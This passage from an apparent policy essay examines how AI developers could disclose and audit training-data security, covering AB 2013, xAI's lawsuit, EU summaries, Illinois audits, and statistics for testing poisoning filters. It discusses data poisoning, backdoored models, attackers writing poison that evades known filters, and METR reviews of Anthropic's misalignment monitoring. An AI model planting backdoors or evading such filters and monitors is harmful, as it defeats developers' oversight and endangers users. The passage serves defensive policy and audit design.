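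The enforcement gap would weaken a duty to disclose security practices the most. Placing the duty in SB 53 instead of AB 2013 would solve part of the problem, because SB 53 explicitly bans false statements and has much larger fines. But an outsider with access only to the model could not tell whether the developer's filter had caught 99% of planted samples or 90%. Unless somebody could inspect the filter or the test records, the developer could publish either number.

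Better drafting could close most of the specification gap. If the aim is to learn whether filters work, the law can require developers to disclose test results. AB 2013 requires them to say whether they cleaned their data, which would not show whether filters work, so a security clause should not copy that requirement.

The impact gap is a smaller but real worry. The likely readers would be business customers and security researchers, who are more able than most consumers to understand a catch rate. They could also compare developers, because two that crawl the same web can filter it very differently. However, a developer could improve its published figure by planting easy-to-catch samples, so the comparison would mean little without a common test.

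### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argues that the law takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, and compels it to speak, which violates the First. It also argues that the law is too vague to follow. If OpenAI learned that xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, the complaint argues, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it, as PPC Land reports. xAI has nevertheless posted a summary, which Johnston finds about as vague as OpenAI's.

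To claim a trade secret, a company has to show that it kept the information secret. xAI therefore told the court that its employees sign confidentiality agreements and that only people with approved access know where it stores its datasets, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. xAI thus publicly described some of its access controls, which a security clause might well cover, and it evidently did not consider that much detail secret.

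On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), but wrote that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). An injunction requires a likelihood of success, not just a possibility. Loring (2026) stresses that the judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

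xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). Bonta replied that AB 2013 requires factual information to help consumers choose between products, which makes it an ordinary regulation of commercial speech, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, supported a relaxed standard of review for such laws in a brief described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). xAI again asked the court to reverse the ruling on 18 November. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, so AB 2013 remains enforceable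 against xAI.

### What the case means for a security clause

How much the trade-secret claim matters depends on how much detail a security clause demands. *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) gives the example of a company with a new method for filtering data. The company could disclose that it filters the data without revealing the method, so a high-level summary would probably not destroy the secret. By the same reasoning, disclosing a filter's catch rate should be fairly safe because the rate doesn't reveal the technique. A duty to publish the filter's design would be much easier to challenge.

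Hattingh also expects SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to survive such challenges more easily than AB 2013, because they concern catastrophic harm, in which the public has a stronger interest, and because, unlike AB 2013, they let developers withhold trade secrets. A security clause in either law would share these advantages, but developers could redact some of what they disclose. Hattingh concedes that disclosure to regulators might serve some of the public interest, which is an argument for putting the sensitive details in a confidential filing.

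The First Amendment claim could be harder to address through drafting. Redaction protects secrets, but it doesn't resolve a company's objection to being compelled to publish the rest. If the Ninth Circuit accepted that argument broadly, the ruling could threaten a security clause in the law of any state in the circuit. A clause that required counts and percentages would at least be plainly factual, and so easier to defend as ordinary commercial disclosure than one that required developers to publish an opinion on whether their defences were adequate.

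### The EU's summary of training content

The EU requires a similar summary from everyone who puts a general-purpose model on its market, but developers must use a standard template. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared 11 of these summaries. The template made it easy to see which developers used licensed data, user data or synthetic data. It was much less informative about the size of the training data, because the top band starts at 10 trillion tokens of text and has no upper limit, so SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, falls into the same band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Google also answered only three of the six questions about sources, so a template does not guarantee complete answers.

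xAI filed a summary too, for Grok 4.5, and reported using all six kinds of source. It could still argue that the names of particular datasets are secret, but hardly that the broad categories are.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that the same company can disclose much more when it follows a template. Unlike OpenAI's California posting, the summary names Common Crawl as a source and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as models that generated synthetic data. But it describes the websites that OpenAI crawled only by type, such as patent repositories and government resources, and names no data vendors. It dates the crawled data from about March 2013, although according to the California posting, OpenAI started collecting data in about 2018. The earlier date may refer to archived pages, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

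Information about sources does have some value for security. Hattingh lists the risk of data poisoning among the reasons why the public might want it. The Assembly committee's analysis of AB 2013 contains a useful parallel: researchers found 3,226 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public image dataset. They could search it because it was public, and anyone who knew which developers had used it could then ask them what they had done about those images. In the same way, a researcher who found poisoned pages in Common Crawl would know from OpenAI's summary that GPT-6 Astra might have trained on them. (An attacker could use the same information to choose a target.)

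The researcher would not know whether OpenAI had filtered out those pages or tested the model for a backdoor. Knowing the type of source helps even less with post-training data, because outsiders can't search a private dataset from an unnamed vendor.

The EU template covers data processing, but only how developers respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content. OpenAI reports using keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching to find illegal material. Developers could describe their checks for tampering in an optional field for other information about processing, where OpenAI entered "N/A". The AI Office could add a question about tampering, though developers might object that the AI Act calls for a summary of the training content, not of the measures that protect it.

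## What an auditor could verify

Outsiders can't check the catch rate a developer publishes for its filter, but an auditor with access to the company's systems could inspect the filter and repeat the test. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the audit will cover training data only if the developer has chosen to make promises about it.

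### The Illinois audit

The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but under the Illinois General Assembly's text, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. A developer that skips the audit risks a fine, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues.

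The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. A briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), predicts few candidates at first, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The firm suggests that cybersecurity auditors could learn what they lack in time. Much of the evidence on training data security consists of access logs, change approvals and vendor contracts, which these auditors already know how to examine. They would therefore be a sensible choice, though they would need other skills to test a poisoning filter.

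Independent auditors may be harder to find than skilled ones. METR, which reviews developers' safety claims, is an obvious candidate, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw any authority given to it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. The Illinois Act bars only financial interests, so social ties would not disqualify anyone, but the auditor must list its staff's conflicts of interest in its report and explain how it manages them.

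The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. Its only security clause covers model weights. If a developer's framework makes a commitment about training data, the developer must keep it, and the audit covers it. Without one, the auditor has no commitment on training data to check. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, which Levi and colleagues read narrowly as controls for complying with the Act.

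Illinois could therefore bring training data security under the audit by adding it to the framework's ten topics. Requiring test results in the transparency report would have the same effect, since Section 10 also covers that report.

Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may forbid them to take notes or copies and may require them to read the materials on its premises. Those terms suit document review, but a right to see materials may not include a right to run experiments, such as feeding bad samples to a filter. Lawmakers who want auditors to run such tests should provide for them explicitly.

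Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact what they see. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, normally gets unredacted Model Reports. But Illinois legislators exempted unredacted audit reports from the state's public records law, so they presumably expected officials to have one sometimes.

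Federal rules could eventually replace Illinois's audit. The state will let developers follow a federal regime instead of its own if it has designated that regime as equivalent. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires the federal regime to include independent audits. But the Act describes those audits as covering risk assessments and incident reporting, not security practices. A developer that switched might never have its data security audited, even if Illinois had added data security to the list of what its own audit covers.

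### Keeping a promise and stopping an attack

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a poisoning filter on all web data before pretraining. The auditor reads the code, picks 50 batches of data at random and finds a log entry for each one showing that the filter ran. The developer has kept its promise, but the filter might still catch nothing except strings of random characters. To learn whether it works, the auditor has to test it on text known to be poisoned, which the Illinois Act doesn't require.

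A review METR (2026) published in May shows how different the two kinds of question are. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey about how people used its model Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. A compliance auditor could have confirmed that the survey took place. METR assessed whether the survey supported Anthropic's conclusion, and decided that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

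Parts of training data security are easier to audit than the risk that people lose control of AI, which has no settled methods of measurement. Cotra (2026), writing about that risk in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. "We take appropriate measures to protect our data" has this defect, but an auditor could test a claim such as "our filter missed fewer than 1% of these samples" and show it to be false.

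### Hashes, logs and vendors

The simplest thing for an auditor to check is a hash. If a file still matches the hash that the developer stored when the file arrived, nobody has changed it since. A file that was already poisoned when it arrived would also match, so a hash cannot show that the data was ever clean.

The auditor also needs to know who could have changed the stored hash, because an insider who can replace both a dataset and its hash leaves no mismatch. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues describe a way to address this in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, an October 2026 review from ETH Zurich. The developer posts the dataset's hash on a public ledger that records the time. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but nobody can swap the dataset afterwards without being detected. They add that a public source of random numbers could then decide which parts of the dataset the developer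 uses and in what order. Someone planting poisoned data could no longer control whether the model saw it, and might have to plant more, which would make it easier to find. Nobody yet knows how well this would work in practice.

Four of the other practices leave similar gaps:

| Practice | Evidence an auditor would need | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Stored copies of a random sample of files, with log entries that lead back to each source | That the source was clean, and that the log lists everything used in training |
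| Access control | Current permissions, the history of changes, and a failed attempt to alter a dataset with only one person's approval | That nobody with legitimate access abused it, alone or with a colleague |
| Vendor checks | Contracts, inspection reports and visits to a few vendors | That the vendor's workers wrote honest examples |
| Response plan | Records of a drill, and a demonstration that the developer can restore an older dataset and model | That the developer would notice a real attack |

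The stored copies matter because web pages change, so an auditor with only a list of addresses could not tell what the model had learned from. Zingg and colleagues also cite research showing that even some developers who claim to be fully transparent keep poor records of where their data came from.

The Illinois Act regulates frontier developers, so it probably gives an auditor no right to inspect the systems of a data vendor such as Mercor. The auditor could read what Mercor told its customers, but after a break-in the useful evidence would be in Mercor's own logs. Developers could solve this by writing a right of inspection into their vendor contracts, and an auditor could easily check whether they had.

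### Testing a filter with planted samples

An auditor would be very unlikely to find poisoned documents by reading a sample of the pretraining data. A dataset of 100 trillion tokens, at about 1,000 tokens per document, holds 100 billion documents. If 250 of them were poisoned, an auditor who read a million at random would have about a 1 in 400 chance of seeing even one, and would then have to recognise it.

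Inspection works better on smaller datasets with more poison in them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) had a language model rate 100 random conversations from each of several fine-tuning datasets for how concerning they looked. It picked out poisoned examples, though less precisely as the share of poison fell. But even the most diluted dataset was 3.125% poison, about 20,000 times the share that was enough to backdoor the largest model in the 250-document experiment.

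A more practical approach is to test the filter. The auditor writes 300 samples of one kind of poison, mixes them with ordinary text without telling the people who run the filter, and counts how many get through. Suppose that the filter catches all 300. It may still miss some samples of this kind, and the auditor wants to know how many it could be missing. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of catching all 300 is

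(1 − *p*)^300.

When *p* is 1%, this comes to 4.9%. A filter that missed 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of such a good result, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate for this kind of sample is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of samples gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

At a miss rate of 1%, an attacker who needs 250 documents to survive has to plant about 25,000. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 samples, all caught:

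| Samples planted, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) | Documents an attacker would have to plant |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | At least 2,600 |
| 300 | 1% | At least 25,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | At least 250,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | At least 2.5 million |

Small tests are therefore almost worthless, and a developer that reported "100% of planted samples caught" without saying how many were planted would tell readers very little. A single failure among the 300 samples would also raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and the attacker would then need only about 16,000 documents.

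These figures apply only to the kind of poison tested. Testing a filter on 3,000 samples of gibberish doesn't show how it would handle fluent, plausible text, and Zingg and colleagues cite attacks in which the poisoned material never appears word for word in the training data. An auditor with 3,000 samples would probably do better to test ten kinds of poison with 300 each, accepting a limit of 1% on every kind instead of 0.1% on one. Ten tests give more chances for a lucky result, so 95% confidence in all ten limits at once would take roughly 530 samples of each kind. The tests would still not cover kinds of poison that nobody has thought of.

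The samples also have to differ from one another. Three hundred near-copies of the same page are little better than one sample, because a filter that catches one will catch them all. The auditor must write the samples independently of the developer, since a developer that saw them in advance could adjust its filter to catch them. That is a reason to publish the number and general type of the samples but keep the texts secret.

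Besides counting false alarms, the auditor must test the same version of the filter, with the same settings, that processed the real training data. If the developer logs a hash of the filter's code with each training run, the auditor can compare it with the hash of the version under test. Running the test on a separate copy of the data prevents samples that the filter misses from ending up in the model.

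Even a well-designed test starts with the bad text already inside the company, so it doesn't show whether a crawler would have collected the text or a vendor would have delivered it. The government-led exercises that Banerjee and Aarne propose could test the whole route, because private security companies would try to poison frontier models from outside. These exercises would be slower and more expensive than planting samples in a filter, and the developer would need a reliable way to remove the poison afterwards.

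### Testing the finished model

An auditor could look for a backdoor in the model instead of examining the data. Lamerton and Roger tried black-box tests, which use only a model's output, on models they had deliberately corrupted, and the tests mostly failed.

An auditor with access to the weights can run other tests. Zingg and colleagues report that detectors of both kinds have found poisoned models but often fail when the bad behaviour needs no trigger. Theoretical work has also shown that someone could plant a backdoor that is undetectable even with full access to the model. A test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

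An auditor can at least measure how weak a developer's search for backdoors is. Lamerton and Roger describe earlier work by Marks and colleagues, in which one team trained models with hidden objectives and another team tried to discover those objectives without being told what they were. An auditor could similarly give the developer's team ten small models, some with a backdoor and some without, and count how many it judges correctly. This is the planted-sample test with models in place of documents. Nobody should be reassured by a team that finds none of the backdoors, and even a team that finds most of them might miss one in a frontier model.

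### Proving which data produced the model

An auditor who has thoroughly checked a dataset and is satisfied with it would still need to verify the developer's claim that it trained its model on that dataset and nothing else. For ordinary software, anyone can check this kind of claim by rebuilding the program from its published code and comparing the two copies bit by bit. Zingg and colleagues conclude that no practical equivalent exists for frontier models.

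Repeating the training would cost far too much, and few organisations have the hardware. Frontier training is also non-deterministic, so the same program running on the same data produces slightly different weights each time. If the auditor's weights differed from the developer's, the auditor could not tell whether somebody had secretly added data or the training had varied on its own.

Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem. In proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the model throughout training, along with the data used between saves, and a checker repeats a few of the steps. Zingg and colleagues consider this method too fragile because later research found weaknesses in it. Zero-knowledge proofs are mathematical certificates that a computation followed specified rules, which a checker can verify without seeing the data or the weights. This would suit developers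 who want to keep both secret, but producing a proof for a training run costs them too much.

Verifiable training controls the small differences between machines that cause random variation, so a second party can repeat a training run and get the same result. It has worked on models with about 1 billion parameters. The second party still has to do a great deal of computing, and the method is not yet efficient enough for frontier models.

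Secure hardware may be the most promising option. In attested training, the developer runs its training program in a sealed part of the chip that outsiders, and even the machine's owner, cannot alter. The process works roughly like this:

1. When training starts, the hardware measures the program loaded into the sealed area and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
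2. The program records hashes of the data it reads and of the weights it produces.
3. The auditor checks the signature, then compares the recorded hashes with the dataset and the model that the developer has presented.

If the developer had changed the program or added data, the hashes would not match. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and assume nobody has broken into the sealed area. Researchers have made this work only for fine-tuning and training small models, mostly because of hardware limits. Newer graphics chips also support sealed areas, and Zingg and colleagues think the limits may soon disappear.

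The public could not check these certificates for a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, because doing so requires the data, the program and the weights. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could have all three. But the certificate would prove only that a particular dataset produced the model, so it would still be valid if that dataset contained 250 poisoned documents.

Until such methods are ready, an auditor could start from a saved copy of the model, repeat a short stretch of training, and check whether the result comes close to the next saved copy. This could reveal that a developer had used an entirely different dataset, but it would probably miss a few hundred extra documents, because their effect could easily be lost in the normal variation. To detect those, the auditor would have to rely on logs and the honesty of the people who keep them.

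### What METR learned from private access

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a useful test of how much difference private access makes, because METR read a version that the public did not. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

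So the public version made one of Anthropic's defences look better than it did to people who had read the full version. There is no reason to think a public account of training data security would be more reliable. A developer could describe its filters accurately but leave out the times they failed, and it might have good reasons to.

METR's work was much less than an audit, however. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight", and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, without inspecting its systems. They could discover that the private text was less reassuring than the public one, but they had no way to tell if the private text was wrong. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A developer in Illinois will have no veto, since the Act requires it to publish at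 least a redacted copy.

The review was about misalignment in general, and there is little sign that anyone outside Anthropic has examined its defences against poisoning as closely. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes about twelve pages to the claim that severe misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely, but less than a page to the claim that "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low", which presumably covers a backdoor planted by an insider.

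METR later got much deeper access for a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and again reached a less reassuring conclusion than the company did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

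METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. Readers could therefore see much less of the reasoning this time. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had secured the right to reveal that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

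The Illinois Act gives auditors no such right. The developer must justify its redactions, but it need not say whether the auditor's conclusion depends on what it removed. This would matter a good deal for training data, because a developer would want to redact the details of its filter. If the published report said that the auditor considered the filter effective, but the next three pages were blacked out, readers would not know whether the filter had been tested on 3,000 planted samples or 30.

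In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees. The commitment, which Gyges quotes, includes training pipelines among the things the evaluators would help assess. With that access, they could plant samples in Anthropic's filters and count how many get through. Whether they do so is up to them and Anthropic, because no American law requires the test or gives anyone else the right to run it.

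## Whether disclosure would help attackers

The main argument against publishing training data security practices is that attackers would read them too. Someone who knows how a filter works can write poisoned data that passes it, so a filter protects a model better while its design is secret. Companies made a similar objection to US securities rules on cybersecurity disclosure, and the state frontier laws partly address it by allowing redactions. The objection is convincing for the design of a filter, but much weaker for most other information a law might require.

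### What an attacker gains from knowing the filter

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filtering algorithms confidential because an attacker who doesn't understand a filter can't keep adjusting poisoned data until it gets through. Zingg and colleagues reviewed research showing that attackers who know how a developer filters its data can indeed write poisoned data that evades the filter. They find this particularly worrying because filtering is one of the few safeguards that still work after a developer releases a model's weights. Knowing what is in the training data can also help attackers. For example, they may learn which languages a model has seen little of, and safety rules are easier to get around in those languages.

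If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who doesn't know its design has to plant 250,000 to get 250 through. An attacker who knows the design and can write text that passes half the time needs only 500. The 50% is only an illustration, but a leak of the design could make an attack hundreds of times easier without changing the catch rate that the developer had published.

Secrecy also protects training data defenses for longer than it protects ordinary software. A criminal can buy an antivirus program and adjust a virus until the program misses it. Someone who plants text on the web has to wait for a developer to collect it, train a model and release the model before trying the backdoor's trigger. If the trigger fails, the attacker can't tell whether the filter removed the text or later training removed the backdoor.

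But Zingg and colleagues were writing about fully open models, whose filtering code anyone can read. A law that required only a catch rate, or a paragraph on the filter's purpose, would reveal far less. The researchers leave it to future research to measure how much each kind of openness adds to the risk.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security specialists distrusted secret designs long before computers existed. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher "should not require secrecy" and should stay safe even if the enemy stole it (Park and Park, 2026, *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*). Only the key, a short piece of information that the users can change, should be secret. An army can pick a new key if the enemy captures the old one, but it has to replace the whole system if it relied on a secret design that the enemy has learned.

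*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes a broad consensus among specialists against relying on hidden designs, but concedes that they may never agree on exactly which kind of openness suits every system.

Many training data security practices work even when attackers know about them. An attacker who knows that a developer checks hashes still can't make an altered file match. A rule that two people must approve every change to a dataset works even if everyone at the company knows about it, and forging a signed log requires the secret key. Developers therefore have little security reason to hide these practices.

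A filter relies on judgements about what suspicious text looks like, and someone who knows those judgements can write text that looks innocent. After a leak, a developer can change an encryption key quickly, but a filter has no key and takes much longer to redesign. The developer could imitate a key by training on a random tenth of the documents that pass the filter. Even an informed attacker would then have to plant ten times as many documents, but the developer would throw away a lot of good data and the filter would be no better at recognising poisoned text.

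So Kerckhoffs's principle is a better argument for finding out how much a filter depends on secrecy than for publishing the filter, for which it is a poor one. In the attack exercises that Banerjee and Aarne propose, the testers start with full knowledge of the defences and lose some of their advantages in each later round. If a filter caught 99.9% of the poison from testers who didn't know its design and 50% from those who did, the developer would know that one leak could remove most of the filter's protection.

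### Who already knows

The people who build a filter and many of their colleagues know its design. Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting the work so that, for example, the team that removes spam doesn't know how another team looks for hidden messages. They acknowledge that this slows everyone down, may produce worse filters and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system. AI models that write or review the filtering code would also have access to the design.

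Outsiders can steal the design of a company's training data filters even if the company keeps it secret. In a fictional scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers use stolen passwords to get into an AI company, work out what its filters miss, and fill public code repositories with text that gets past them. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, and states are also the best able to steal a filter's design. Secrecy works best against outsiders with few resources, who are more numerous but less dangerous.

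Some attacks don't require any knowledge of the filter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created poisoned data that defenders could not filter out even when they knew exactly how it had been made. The data survived all 11 data-level defences the researchers tried, so a secret filter of the same kind would probably have done no better. The researchers recommend auditing the finished model as well as filtering the data. Results like this are one reason Banerjee and Aarne want research agencies such as DARPA, the US military's research funder, to pay for work on detecting tampered models.

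### What secrecy hides

Secrecy also protects developers that have no defence. Park and Park quote the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote in 2004 that before software bugs were routinely published, companies "denied their existence and wouldn't bother fixing them". Customers didn't know any better and bought the products. A developer that has never tested its filters can likewise say that it keeps its methods confidential for security reasons, and its customers can't tell it from a careful competitor.

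Park and Park built a mathematical model of a related argument, that hidden systems attract the wrong people. In the model, hackers choose which system to search for flaws. Some report what they find and others exploit it. Looking inside a closed system costs a hacker an amount *k*, while looking inside an open one is free. If *V* is the value of a flaw, *P* the hacker's chance of finding it first and *z* the strength of the hacker's motivation, the hacker picks the closed system only when

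*z* × (*V*·*P* for the closed system − *V*·*P* for the open system) > *k*.

Exploiting or selling a flaw usually pays far more than reporting it, so malicious hackers tend to have a higher *z* and are more willing to put in the effort. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, malicious ones are more likely to find the flaws first in a closed system than in an open one. A small number can be enough, because if five hackers on average examine a system, the chance that nobody examines it is below 1%.

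The model is only partly relevant to filters. Well-meaning researchers can find a filter's flaws only if they can examine it, and a paragraph in a transparency report wouldn't let them do that. Publishing the code would, but it would help attackers immediately. The evidence from ordinary software is also less one-sided than the model. Zingg and colleagues cite a study that found no significant difference between open and closed programs in the number or severity of their flaws.

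Developers can get much of the benefit of outside scrutiny by inviting testers in, without publishing their designs first. Charnock and colleagues give two examples of this. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave government testers in the US and the UK unpublished versions of their safety classifiers, and used the flaws the testers found to strengthen the classifiers.

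### Flaws that are hard to patch

People usually publish software flaws to get them fixed. A company can often fix the code in a few lines and send the update to its customers. Poisoned models are much harder to repair. Zingg and colleagues report that cheap methods, such as a little further training, are unreliable and sometimes only leave the problem better hidden. The only sure remedy is to retrain the model from scratch.

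If a developer discovered a backdoor in a model it was selling and published the trigger, anyone could use it before a repair was ready. The developer of a closed model could block inputs containing the trigger or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The developer should therefore tell the regulator and the affected customers first, and publish the details once the trigger no longer works.

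A weakness in a filter is easier to deal with, because a filter is ordinary software that the developer can improve before the next training run. Outsiders also can't add text to the training data of a finished model. Once a developer has replaced a filter, it can usually describe the old one's weaknesses at little risk, if the new filter doesn't share them. Before doing so, the developer should run the new filter over any old data it kept, to check whether anyone had already exploited those weaknesses.

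### Sorting disclosures by risk

Charnock and colleagues provide a useful method for deciding what to publish, although they write about models that developers use internally. They consider four kinds of information: what the models can do, what the company uses them for, which safeguards it applies, and how it governs their use. For each, they ask what outsiders would gain from disclosure, what harm it could do, and whether a summary, a delay or a smaller audience would prevent that harm.

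Outsiders who know that an internal model is a variant of a public one can infer what safety training it probably had. But the information could reveal a company's plans to its competitors. Charnock and colleagues would give it to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay. They also separate alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. Describing a monitoring system might help someone attack it, but describing how a company trains a model to be honest seldom shows anyone how to attack the model.

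Training data security consists mostly of safeguards, so it needs more caution. The same method gives roughly these results:

| Disclosure | What an attacker could learn | Who could safely receive it |
|---|---|---|
| That a practice exists | Very little | The public |
| Who is responsible for it | Whom to bribe or deceive, if the developer names people | The public, by job title; the regulator, by name |
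| Test results | Roughly how much poison to plant, and which developer is weakest | The public, as overall figures; the regulator and auditor, in full |
| Data sources | Where to plant poison, and which vendors to break into | The public, for broad sources and past dates; the regulator, for vendors and future dates |
| Filter design | How to write poison that passes | An auditor, on the developer's premises |
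| Known gaps | Which attack would work today | The regulator and auditor; the public, after a repair |

Some evidence weighs against disclosing even that a defence exists. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied attacks that change an image slightly so that a model mislabels it. They ran nine attacks against defended and undefended models on two image datasets. The attacker prepares each image on a stand-in model, and usually does best when the stand-in and the target are both defended or both undefended. If the defender doesn't disclose whether the target is defended, the attacker has to guess which kind of stand-in to use. In one case, the defender's best strategy was to leave the model undefended about 22% of the time.

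Announcing the choice helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, but only by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could choose the best of the nine attacks, the advantage was 0.18 points on one collection and zero on the other. The advantage is probably even smaller for training data. Poison that can pass a filter should work just as well where there is no filter, so a careful attacker will prepare for one anyway. Hiding whether a filter exists would then mostly help the developers that don't have one.

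It is harder to decide whether test results should be disclosed. A table showing that a filter catches 99.9% of gibberish but only 90% of insecure code would show attackers which kind of poison is more likely to get through. Publishing only an average would hide this weakness from attackers, but also from customers. One solution is to publish the lowest catch rate without naming the kind of poison, such as "at least 90% of every kind tested". Customers would then see the worst result, but attackers would still have to guess which kind of poison produced it.

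Publication could also discourage testing. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's concern that companies may avoid looking closely at their own practices if they have to publish what they find. A law could limit this by requiring a minimum number of tests. It could also have developers send details of failures to a regulator instead of publishing them.

Disclosing when a developer will next collect data would help attackers more than disclosing where the data comes from. Attackers already know that developers crawl the web, and the EU summaries name some of the collections they use. But the Wikipedia attack described earlier depends on knowing when somebody will copy a page. Past collection dates are much safer to publish, and they still help researchers trace a known attack.

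Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers report what share of the changes to their training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what method. A training data clause could adopt this disclosure almost unchanged. They rank it among their four priorities because they think it is informative and places little burden on developers. They add that the number of defects found in those reviews may belong in a private report to the regulator.

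### Confidential filings and the risk of theft

Developers could file information confidentially when it is too sensitive to publish. Charnock and colleagues point out that California already requires large frontier developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's law imposes a similar duty. A legislature could add training data security to those reports without creating a new procedure.

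Charnock and colleagues would protect sensitive documents with encrypted transfers and secure platforms like those auditors use. But encrypting transfers does not help if an intruder gets into the regulator's own systems. An office that held every leading developer's filter designs would be an attractive target for an intelligence service that wanted to poison a model. One break-in could expose them all, much as the breach at Mercor reportedly exposed details of several customers' projects. The spies would keep the theft secret, so developers might rely on the stolen filters for years.

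The regulator can best protect the designs by not holding them. It can learn most of what it needs from test results and a list of practices, and its staff can read a design at the developer's offices, as auditors in Illinois may have to do. The developer could also file a hash of the document that describes the filter. If something went wrong later, the regulator could demand the document and use the hash to check that nobody had rewritten it.

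Officials who can't keep copies will find it harder to compare developers or to consult outside experts, and an office with a small staff may make few visits. But if officials did keep copies, the regulator's computers would need to be as secure as those of the best-protected developer, which a state emergency management agency is unlikely to achieve.

### Shared threat reports

A threat report reveals much less about a developer than a description of its defences would, because it only describes the attack. If the developer that found 200 poisoned examples in a vendor's delivery told its competitors which vendor sent them and what they looked like, the competitors could search their own data without anyone having to explain how a filter works.

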